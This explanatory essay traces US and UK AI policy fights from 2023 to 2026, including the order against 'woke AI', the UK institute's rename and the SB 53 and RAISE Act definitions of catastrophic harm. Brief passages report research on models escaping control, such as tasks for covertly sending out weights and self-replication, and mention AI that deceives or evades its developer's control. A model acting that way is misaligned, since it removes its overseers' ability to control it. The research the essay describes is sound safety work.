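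In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen discussed five dangers of AI. He rejected the claims that it would kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or create ruinous inequality. He accepted only the fifth, that AI will help "bad people to do bad things", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023).

He divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that had favoured banning alcohol in the United States. Baptists thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers made money by selling alcohol illegally. In his comparison, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules that keep out competitors.

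Andreessen discussed AI that produces hate speech and misinformation when he addressed the concern that AI could ruin society. He had sat on Facebook's board since 2008 and expected AI companies to face the same pressure as social media companies. He accepted that some material, such as child sexual abuse images, should be off limits. But he argued that once a company has a system for blocking content, governments and activists will keep demanding that it block more. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of the essay, describes the people who impose such rules as narrow coastal elites. A line from this part of the essay became the headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023).

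Andreessen told his readers that the people who feared extinction were frustrated by the changing terms and now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", which he granted was at least clear. He wrongly attributed the term "AI alignment" to people worried about social harms, when people worried about extinction had adopted it themselves. He rejected both groups' concerns, and that October he published a manifesto listing ideas that he blamed for demoralising society. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

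His argument about growing censorship fits rules on opinions better than tests for catastrophic risks. A company can check whether its model helps people make a pathogen without deciding which political views are acceptable. But companies often used the same filters and training for both, so he had some reason to expect one set of rules to grow into the other.

### Chau on Gemini and Biden's order

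On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that addressed both AI safety and AI ethics. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results and directed federal agencies to guard against discrimination. Even its definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" along with unforeseen behaviour and misuse.

Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, a group that lobbied against restrictions on AI, argued that Biden's order had probably contributed to Gemini's politics and might amount to unconstitutional racism by the state. In From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, he used Google's technical paper on the model to argue that Google had given Gemini far-left opinions through fine-tuning, the later stage of training. His main evidence was a set of datasets about stereotypes, which he said put opposition to stereotypes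 ahead of accuracy. He also said Google's paper attributed the composition of certain groups to the order.

A reference to the order shows that Google had read it, but doesn't show that Google changed the model because of it. OpenAI had begun rewriting prompts for DALL-E 2 fifteen months before Biden signed the order. A dataset for measuring stereotypes changes a model's answers only if developers act on the results. Chau acknowledged that establishing the administration's exact role might take a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry.

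### The campaign and the congressional investigations

Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order before Gemini could generate images of people. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he also promised that on his first day back in office he would "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024).

In July 2024, the Republican Party adopted a platform that called for repealing Biden's executive order on AI, which it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (Fortune, 2024). The party said it instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, calls the plank an unsurprising backlash to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, through a massive executive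 order. His explanation has little to do with race or sex.

Republicans in Congress came to AI through their work on social media. A House Judiciary subcommittee had been investigating how federal officials dealt with social media companies over posts about elections and COVID-19. In February 2024, about two weeks before the Gemini pictures, it published a report on the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican in the House, describes the findings in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, an article on her website. She writes that the foundation gave universities and non-profits multi-million-dollar grants for AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale".

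The committee followed this in December 2024 with *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report on AI models themselves. It recommended that the government stop funding research on censorship and stay out of companies' decisions about algorithms and data when those decisions concerned misinformation or bias.

The grants were real, but software that finds false claims becomes censorship only if someone uses it to suppress them. The courts had not settled the argument about social media either. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts, because they had not tied their injuries closely enough to the officials' actions. The court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

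Senator Ted Cruz of Texas attacked AI safety more directly. In a letter of 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he told the attorney general that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. That week, GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute were hosting a conference in San Francisco on "frontier AI safety frameworks", which are companies' plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. GovAI told Reuters that it was aware of his request.

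Cruz wrote that some technocrats and academics believed AI posed severe risks to "safety", which they defined as disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and "risks to the environment". He cited the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covers all three subjects, but also cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which Cruz left out. He also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because its list of risks included unemployment and inequality.

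He argued that people who exaggerate such risks want control over what citizens can read and say. He pointed out that Biden's officials wanted AI developers to limit misinformation and hate speech, the same concerns that a federal cybersecurity agency had cited when it dealt with social media posts in 2020. He added that the European Union had used its new technology laws against Elon Musk's platform, X.

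The Senate Commerce Committee developed this history after Cruz became its chairman. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which it published in 2025, is mostly about that cybersecurity agency, but the last part accuses Biden's officials of starting to build "a censorship apparatus for AI". The main evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, which in 2024 advised AI developers to manage risks such as hateful content, harmful bias and misinformation. The committee also objected that red-teaming, which used to mean looking for security holes, now included looking for discrimination.

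The committee was right that the meaning of red-teaming had widened, but its summary of NIST's advice omits the first risk on NIST's list, which was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The advice was also voluntary, though the committee argued that it was more than guidance because the administration expected companies that had signed a voluntary pledge to go through related tests.

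### Vance's speech and the renamed institute

Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Fortune, 2025).

Vice President JD Vance delivered this message in Paris on 11 February, at a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He recalled image generators that had portrayed George Washington as Black and American soldiers in the First World War as women. He called this ridiculous, but drew the lesson that American AI must be free of ideological bias and never restrict free speech.

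Vance supported online safety rules that stop predators from preying on children, but he distinguished them from rules that stop adults from reading opinions their government considers misinformation. He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask who would benefit, which is Andreessen's point about bootleggers. He didn't explain how the risk of losing control of AI fitted into this.

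In March, NIST changed the agreement it uses with outside scientists who work with the US AI Safety Institute. WIRED first reported the change in a story that EMEA Tribune reposted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The new agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted. NIST instead asked scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content. The change affected both ethics researchers and people worried about catastrophe, since it removed a term for each group's field.

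On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" but gave no example of the institute censoring anything.

CAISI kept much of the work that safety advocates cared about. Lutnick told it to test models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. FedScoop judged that its main role was "more or less the same". In May 2026, NIST also took "Safety" out of the name of the institute's consortium of outside organisations, but ANSI (2026) lists working groups in the new consortium on chemical and biological security and on bias in generative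 AI.

### The July 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells the heads of federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
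- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's broad definition of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

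Only federal agencies have to obey the order directly, but it affects companies through their contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace.

In the order, Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names no company, but all three examples match complaints about Gemini in February 2024.

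The rules don't fit their main example well. They apply to models that produce text, but an image generator made the pictures of the pope and the Vikings, and agencies only have to consider whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI. Trump also blamed the model's training, whereas Solana's sources at Google described separate software that rewrote people's requests. The second principle does address that software well, because users couldn't see the words it added. A company that told users about the rewriting might be allowed to continue it.

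### Guidance and enforcement

The White House budget office had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order and took 141. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025 (Vought, 2025). It repeats the second principle but omits the words "such as DEI".

Most of the guidance is about paperwork. An agency that wants a language model must ask the seller for four things:

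1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model card, system card or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
3. instructions or tutorials for users
4. a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters, red-teaming, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political subjects. Vought told agencies not to demand a model's weights if they could avoid it.

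Some of these tools come from AI ethics. Mitchell helped invent model cards, and paired prompts work like the paired candidates in a hiring audit. Vought probably chose these tools because companies already produced them. Still, the order opposes ideas associated with AI ethics and now depends partly on the field's methods.

The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages their operators to follow it where they can. Agencies had to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026 and should, where practicable, add the new terms to existing contracts before extending them. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

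There is little public evidence of enforcement. In May 2026, two months after the deadline, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter saying that new requests for language models must include the principles. By late 2026, no agency appeared to have announced rejecting a model or ending a contract under this order because of biased answers. The government's dispute with Anthropic that year began over a different issue, the company's limits on military use. Companies may have changed their models to avoid trouble, but outsiders can't easily tell such changes from ordinary updates.

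### Objections from civil liberties and civil rights groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy a "civil liberties nightmare". It accepted that the government can buy services that reflect its own views, but argued that the government cannot use its purchases to influence what information everyone else can get. A company that trains one model for all its customers might change everyone's answers to keep a federal contract.

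A 2013 Supreme Court decision gives this objection some legal support. The court ruled that Congress could choose which anti-AIDS programmes to fund but could not require the groups running them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as their own. The order's defenders can reply that it sets conditions only on the product the government buys. Vought's guidance also covers customisable instructions and filters, which would let a company adjust the version it sells to an agency without changing the public one. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether companies do this.

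The order is also hard to reconcile with what Republicans in Congress had recommended. The House committee wanted the government to stay out of companies' decisions about bias in AI, and the Senate committee wanted protections against officials who curtail speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms". An official who rewards companies for removing "ideological dogmas" also influences what models say.

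Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the Associated Press that there was no such thing as woke AI, only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Civil rights groups feared that companies would stop correcting their models for bias, and the order's wording adds to that risk. An official could call OpenAI's reweighting of DALL-E 2's training images "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", even though it undid a distortion caused by the company's own filters. But the order forbids discrimination in either direction, so it would also cover models that favour Black job applicants, which ethics researchers don't want.

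The administration argues first for accuracy. Civil servants use these models for research and analysis, so an answer that distorts history for political reasons is a faulty product whichever party is in power. Trump told the budget office to allow for technical limits and let companies comply in different ways. He also let companies meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their choices. Mhairi Aitken had wanted this kind of disclosure when she criticised OpenAI for adding hidden words to prompts.

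This defence is strongest for hidden instructions and plain errors of fact. It is weaker for the definition of DEI, because researchers study whether systemic racism explains particular inequalities. A model that accurately reported their findings could satisfy the first principle, but a company's lawyers might still worry that it violated the second.

### Whether safety advocates influenced the policy

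Safety advocates were complaining about content rules by 2022, early enough that they could have influenced the 2025 policy. Andreessen's essay is the clearest sign that they did. He repeated their complaint about terminology, including the joke name, to readers who had probably never visited LessWrong. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at his firm, later became a White House adviser on AI, so the idea could have reached the government through him. But the complaint was an aside in the essay. Andreessen drew his argument about censorship from social media and would have had it without the safety advocates.

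No official appears to have cited safety advocates in support of the policy. Trump's order, Vance's speech and Vought's guidance don't mention any. Chau took his Gemini screenshots from Solana, who isn't a safety advocate. Cruz did cite Bengio and GovAI, but as influences he wanted to stop.

Some phrases recur from one official document to the next. "Human flourishing" appears in the Republican platform and then in NIST's agreement with scientists. "Ideological bias" appears in the January order, Vance's speech, the agreement and the July order. None of these documents contains "notkilleveryoneism" or Yitz's "safety theater". The July order does call DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", but "existential threat" is a common phrase in politics.

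Musk is the hardest person to classify. He was calling "woke" AI deadly by December 2022, and he spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. If he counts as a safety advocate, he is a good candidate for one who influenced the policy. But Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares all rejected his plan for making AI safe. The Musk remark that Cruz quoted in his letter was about politicians who say they want to stop misinformation, and it didn't mention AI.

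Older political fights explain the order better. In May 2020, after Twitter attached fact-checks to his posts, Trump signed an order on "preventing online censorship". That September, the activist Christopher Rufo went on Fox News to attack diversity training in federal agencies. Within days, Vought, who also ran the budget office then, told agencies to stop paying for training on critical race theory. Trump soon extended similar limits to federal contractors. By the end of 2020, the main parts of the 2025 policy were in place: the complaint about censorship, the list of forbidden ideas and the use of contracts to enforce it.

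Rufo also had a documented part in the AI order. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that he told colleagues to call Rufo when they asked how to define "woke". On the day Trump signed the order, Rufo praised it in a post that appears in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*. Safety advocates have no comparable link to the drafting.

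Yudkowsky's remarks to Semafor in March 2024 came too late to have prompted Trump's promise in Iowa or Chau's article. Cruz could have read them before writing his letter, but he treated work to prevent extinction and content rules as one project, although Yudkowsky wanted to keep that work separate from other causes. Cruz targeted a group that was holding a conference on severe risks.

Safety researchers may have helped Cruz more by working with people who had other concerns. Bengio's report was for about thirty governments that wanted a broad survey of risks, so its table of contents listed bias and the environment alongside loss of control, and Cruz could make his case by quoting only part of the list.

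## How safety advocates separated catastrophic risk from speech rules, 2024–2026

From 2024, some safety advocates tried to separate catastrophic risk from bias and disinformation. Senator Ted Cruz had treated all three as part of the same project. The advocates described AI risk to Republicans as a national security issue and backed state bills that covered mass deaths and enormous financial losses but not offensive text or discrimination. The British government made a similar distinction when it renamed its AI Safety Institute.

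### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong in November 2024, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its staff had spent the previous months talking to Republican congressional aides and think tank researchers, work they considered neglected. In a survey AE Studio had run that year, more than 98% of effective altruists and alignment researchers did not call themselves conservative, a group that includes libertarians and centrists as well as liberals.

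AE Studio argued that conservatives should naturally want to prevent human extinction because they want to preserve what earlier generations built. Its model was Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who studied how a nuclear war might go at a time when most people refused to think about one. The company also appealed to rivalry with China, arguing that an AI outside US control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would. It wanted alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, funded by government and business, instead of restrictive regulation.

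AE Studio distinguished AI safety work from "less serious attempts to just make AI woke". It complained that the left had often "conflated existential risk with concerns about bias", and it called Kamala Harris's remarks on existential risk "DEI-flavored". It also warned that the right might dismiss all safety work as "woke AI" posturing. Five Democrats and no Republicans had recently signed a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, and AE Studio suspected that both parties would have signed it six to eight months earlier.

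AE Studio said its meetings with policymakers went well. Its staff explained how little developers understand about how their models work and described security holes at the leading AI companies. Some policymakers then suggested measures of their own, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute. But AE Studio didn't name these policymakers, and it acknowledged in a footnote that it had an interest in the outcome, because it was asking the government to fund the kind of research it does.

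The pitch also depends on the hope that some techniques can make AI both safer and more capable. Such techniques would have a negative "alignment tax", which is whatever a developer gives up in cost or performance to make a system aligned. AE Studio hoped for a negative tax because it expected a Republican government to reject anything that made AI less capable. One LessWrong reader replied that aligned behaviour makes today's models more useful because getting them to behave well is still a large part of the challenge, but that a model capable of causing a catastrophe by itself may already behave well enough to sell. Making that behaviour reliable could then cost money without improving the product. If this reader is right, AE Studio's argument would not hold for models that dangerous.

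AE Studio had cited Yudkowsky's old warning that politics is the mind-killer, but another reader of *Making a conservative case for alignment* thought AE Studio had drawn the wrong lesson from it. The reader wrote that an argument designed for one party will put off the other, and that even the word "conservative" in the title risked making AI a partisan issue, like face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. This reader wanted advocates to give the same apolitical arguments to whoever was in power.

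Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who worries about extinction from AI, tied the issue to new cultural disputes when he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, whereas AE Studio had tried to separate it from an old one. In *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, he explained that he had told conservatives superintelligence would undermine the dignity of work through mass unemployment and the sanctity of marriage through "AI sexbots", because they tend to care about both. He said he wasn't trying to make AI a conservative cause, and that with liberals he would talk about inequality. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* more cautiously recommends choosing projects that fit American security and economic interests.

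### Ngo on anarchy and concentrated power

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought safety advocates needed to understand politics much better, not just choose better words. In a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston shortly before the 2024 election, he said their movement had grown influential enough to do serious harm. He admitted he was being deliberately provocative when he blamed environmentalism for climate change because it had blocked nuclear power. He feared that AI safety could similarly do harm by helping to centralise power, obstructing useful research with bad regulation, or just making AI "really annoying".

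Ngo offered a simple model of two political forces. Technology lets a few talented people affect the whole world, and bureaucracy keeps growing because nobody can easily stop it. People who worry about the power of small groups see AI risk as anarchy, such as terrorists using a model to make a bioweapon, and they want central control. Those who worry about bureaucracy want to spread control widely, because they see AI risk as concentrated power, with a few officials or companies using AI to influence an entire country.

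He associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Elon Musk. He thought both sides had reasonable points and was afraid they would end up almost at war. He suggested writing AI rules with strong checks and balances, as in the US Constitution.

If Ngo's model is right, AE Studio's approach may have a limit. Someone who fears that a handful of companies will decide what everybody reads is worried about both speech and concentrated power. Even if an advocate promises that a new agency will ignore offensive jokes, this person may still distrust any agency strong enough to stop a bioweapon.

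One reader pointed out that the American left also fights concentrated power, through antitrust cases and criticism of social media algorithms, so the parties don't divide as neatly as Ngo's model suggested. Another corrected his claim that regulation explained why the US economy had outgrown Europe's, pointing to population growth. Between 2000 and 2022, the American economy grew by about 55% and the European Union's by 35%, while their populations grew by about 20% and 5%. With Europe's population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36). Ngo had told his audience that he leaned to the right and that they shouldn't take the model too seriously.

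### The UK's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

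JD Vance had given his Paris speech three days earlier, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle "struck a very similar note". Britain, like the United States, had also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The timing suggests that the British government wanted to please Washington, but no official gave that as a reason.

Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025), a spokesperson for his department went further, claiming that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities". But Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had promised that it would examine "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Both statements could be true if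 bias was part of the institute's job but received little attention.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition the government had launched with up to £400,000, compared with the institute's initial £100 million. In a statement to Parliament the same day, he said the institute's work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

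People on the ethics side were dismayed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and couldn't tell whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was dropping. In a statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he noted that the *International AI Safety Report* lists bias, discrimination and privacy among the well-established harms of AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

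Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had a different objection. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned that armed forces and intelligence agencies were adopting models that attackers could exploit, and that those models might be approved too early after a superficial check "under the banner of security." She didn't mention bias. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release that announced the institute's new name.

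Safety groups had mixed feelings about the change. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for rules on catastrophic risk, didn't regret the loss of bias work, but it feared that the UK institute would study only how people misuse AI and neglect systems that fail or deceive on their own. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares this to worrying only about the pilot and ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement that MacKenzie published as *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

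The Center for AI Policy's fear didn't come true. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes a programme on autonomous systems, which studies whether models could escape human control. The institute's researchers built 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as secretly sending out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job. The institute also kept some work related to misinformation, since the agenda covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, but the agenda does not list bias as a research area.

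### What the state bills count as harm

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on the condition that lawmakers amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. All three bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

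The definitions below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from the passages of New York's law quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of harm** | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
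| **Weapons** | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Same as SB 53 |
| **Attacks and crimes** | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Same as SB 53 |
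| **Loss of control** | Not listed separately | A model evading the control of its developer or user | Same as SB 53 |
| **Anything else** | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments brought New York's law into line with California's. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for companies to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

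SB 53 covers a harm only if it is large enough and happens in one of the ways the law lists. A chatbot that insults users or draws Black Vikings meets neither condition. Even if a model unfairly rejected so many job applicants that they lost more than $1 billion in wages, the law wouldn't cover it, because unfair hiring doesn't involve a weapon, a cyberattack, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control.

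SB 53 covers some text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. But it excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and it doesn't order companies to block anything in particular. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

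Some people had feared that officials would use SB 1047 against speech. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong user imagined Newsom demanding that the attorney general shut down Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, over posts on X. The attorney general would have to tell him that the bill covered only catastrophic harm, "not mean posts on X". The user thought a court would be very unlikely to find $500 million in damage. But the user overlooked the clause on "other grave harms", the one part of the bill's definition of harm that an ambitious official might have tried to interpret broadly. Even that clause required harm to public safety or security as severe as the other examples. SB 53 has no such clause, so the user's argument fits that bill better.

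Musk supported SB 1047 although he had called "woke" AI deadly, so at least one prominent critic of content rules distinguished them from rules on catastrophic risk. Newsom vetoed the bill on the grounds that it singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system was being used for risky or important decisions. Censorship was not among his reasons, which were closer to how AI ethics researchers think.

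Some language from AI ethics remains in the parts of the California bills about CalCompute, a public computing service. Under SB 1047, CalCompute would have supported AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 mentions "safe and equitable AI research". This language doesn't affect what companies have to report.

States continued to address bias in separate laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer matters. Colorado, for example, passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024.

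Safety organisations seem to have relied more on these definitions than on public arguments about free speech. In 2025, few appear to have said outright that rules on catastrophic risk aren't censorship, or to have made that argument in response to Trump's July order against "woke AI". Groups that regard content rules as somebody else's subject have little reason to comment on them, but those that stayed silent also left civil liberties and civil rights groups to criticise the order without their help.

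### Objections to a narrow definition

Critics say a narrow definition leaves out people AI is already harming. Birtwistle mentioned scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, the tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Some families lost their homes. SB 53 would almost certainly not cover a similar case, even if a frontier model caused it.

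The objection is weaker against the bills than against the British decision, because a state that passes a law on catastrophic risk can also pass one against discrimination. The UK institute has limited staff and unusual access to the companies' models. When its managers drop a subject, nobody else in government may be able to test those models for it.

Narrowing "safety" to catastrophic risk may also concede that work on bias is partisan. The Center for AI Policy wrote that "safety" had come to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue", and that the merit of preventing bias was debatable. It contrasted this with the "objective harm" of malfunctioning AI. But an error rate in face recognition is as objective as a power grid failure, and Republicans also object to bias when they think a model favours Black or female applicants. When safety groups treat all work on bias as partisan,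 they make conservatives less likely to listen to ethics researchers.

SB 53 is evidence against the third objection, that safety groups lose allies on the left by defining catastrophic risk narrowly. Its sponsors were Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a large union, the Service Employees International Union, among the supporters, along with a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies. None of these groups made its support conditional on adding bias to the definition. They may have been more willing to accept the narrow definition because California was considering other bills on work and discrimination.

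### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have affected laws on discrimination, deepfakes and children's safety as well as catastrophic risk. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, and so did seventeen Republican governors, child safety campaigners, musicians, unions, civil rights organisations and AI safety groups.

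Some Republicans were also becoming uneasy about AI itself. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported in June that the prospect of a ten-year ban had made "even the right" nervous about what might go wrong. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both opposed the ban.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Her state has many musicians and had passed a law against AI imitations of their voices. She said the compromise could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

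Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost. Blackburn's phrase shows that the coalition hadn't separated safety from speech, because conservatives' main complaint against these companies was that they censored people. Each group had its own state laws to protect, so they could all oppose the ban without agreeing on what "safety" meant.

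The vote therefore partly supports the critics, since safety groups won alongside people who cared about children, artists and discrimination, and would have had little chance alone. But it doesn't show that safety groups should have written those concerns into SB 53, because the coalition held together while its members pursued separate laws.

### How much conservative support the separation won

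The best evidence that this separation worked in Washington is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, the same day Trump signed the order against "woke AI". The plan told the federal standards body to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, but it kept some of the safety advocates' concerns, recommending research on controlling AI systems and tests for dangers such as biological weapons.

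Safety advocates may have contributed to this through Dean Ball, who helped write the plan. After the 2024 election, he wrote *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* for Hyperdimensional in response to safety advocates who thought Republicans were "anti AI safety" and saw Trump's victory as a disaster. AE Studio had cited his view that Republicans might be better placed to work on alignment because they were less likely to attach unrelated causes to a policy. But Ball had opposed SB 1047, so he was hardly carrying out the safety groups' programme. Officials worried about China and terrorism had their own reasons to test models for weapons risks.

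In October 2025, conservatives including Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement didn't include content rules, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

Other Republicans had been worried about AI before safety advocates began separating catastrophic risk from speech rules. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, more than a year before AE Studio published its case. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party in 2021, when few of them could have heard of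 AI safety. The results don't distinguish fear of extinction from fear of unemployment or censorship, but they show that safety advocates didn't have to create Republican unease about AI.

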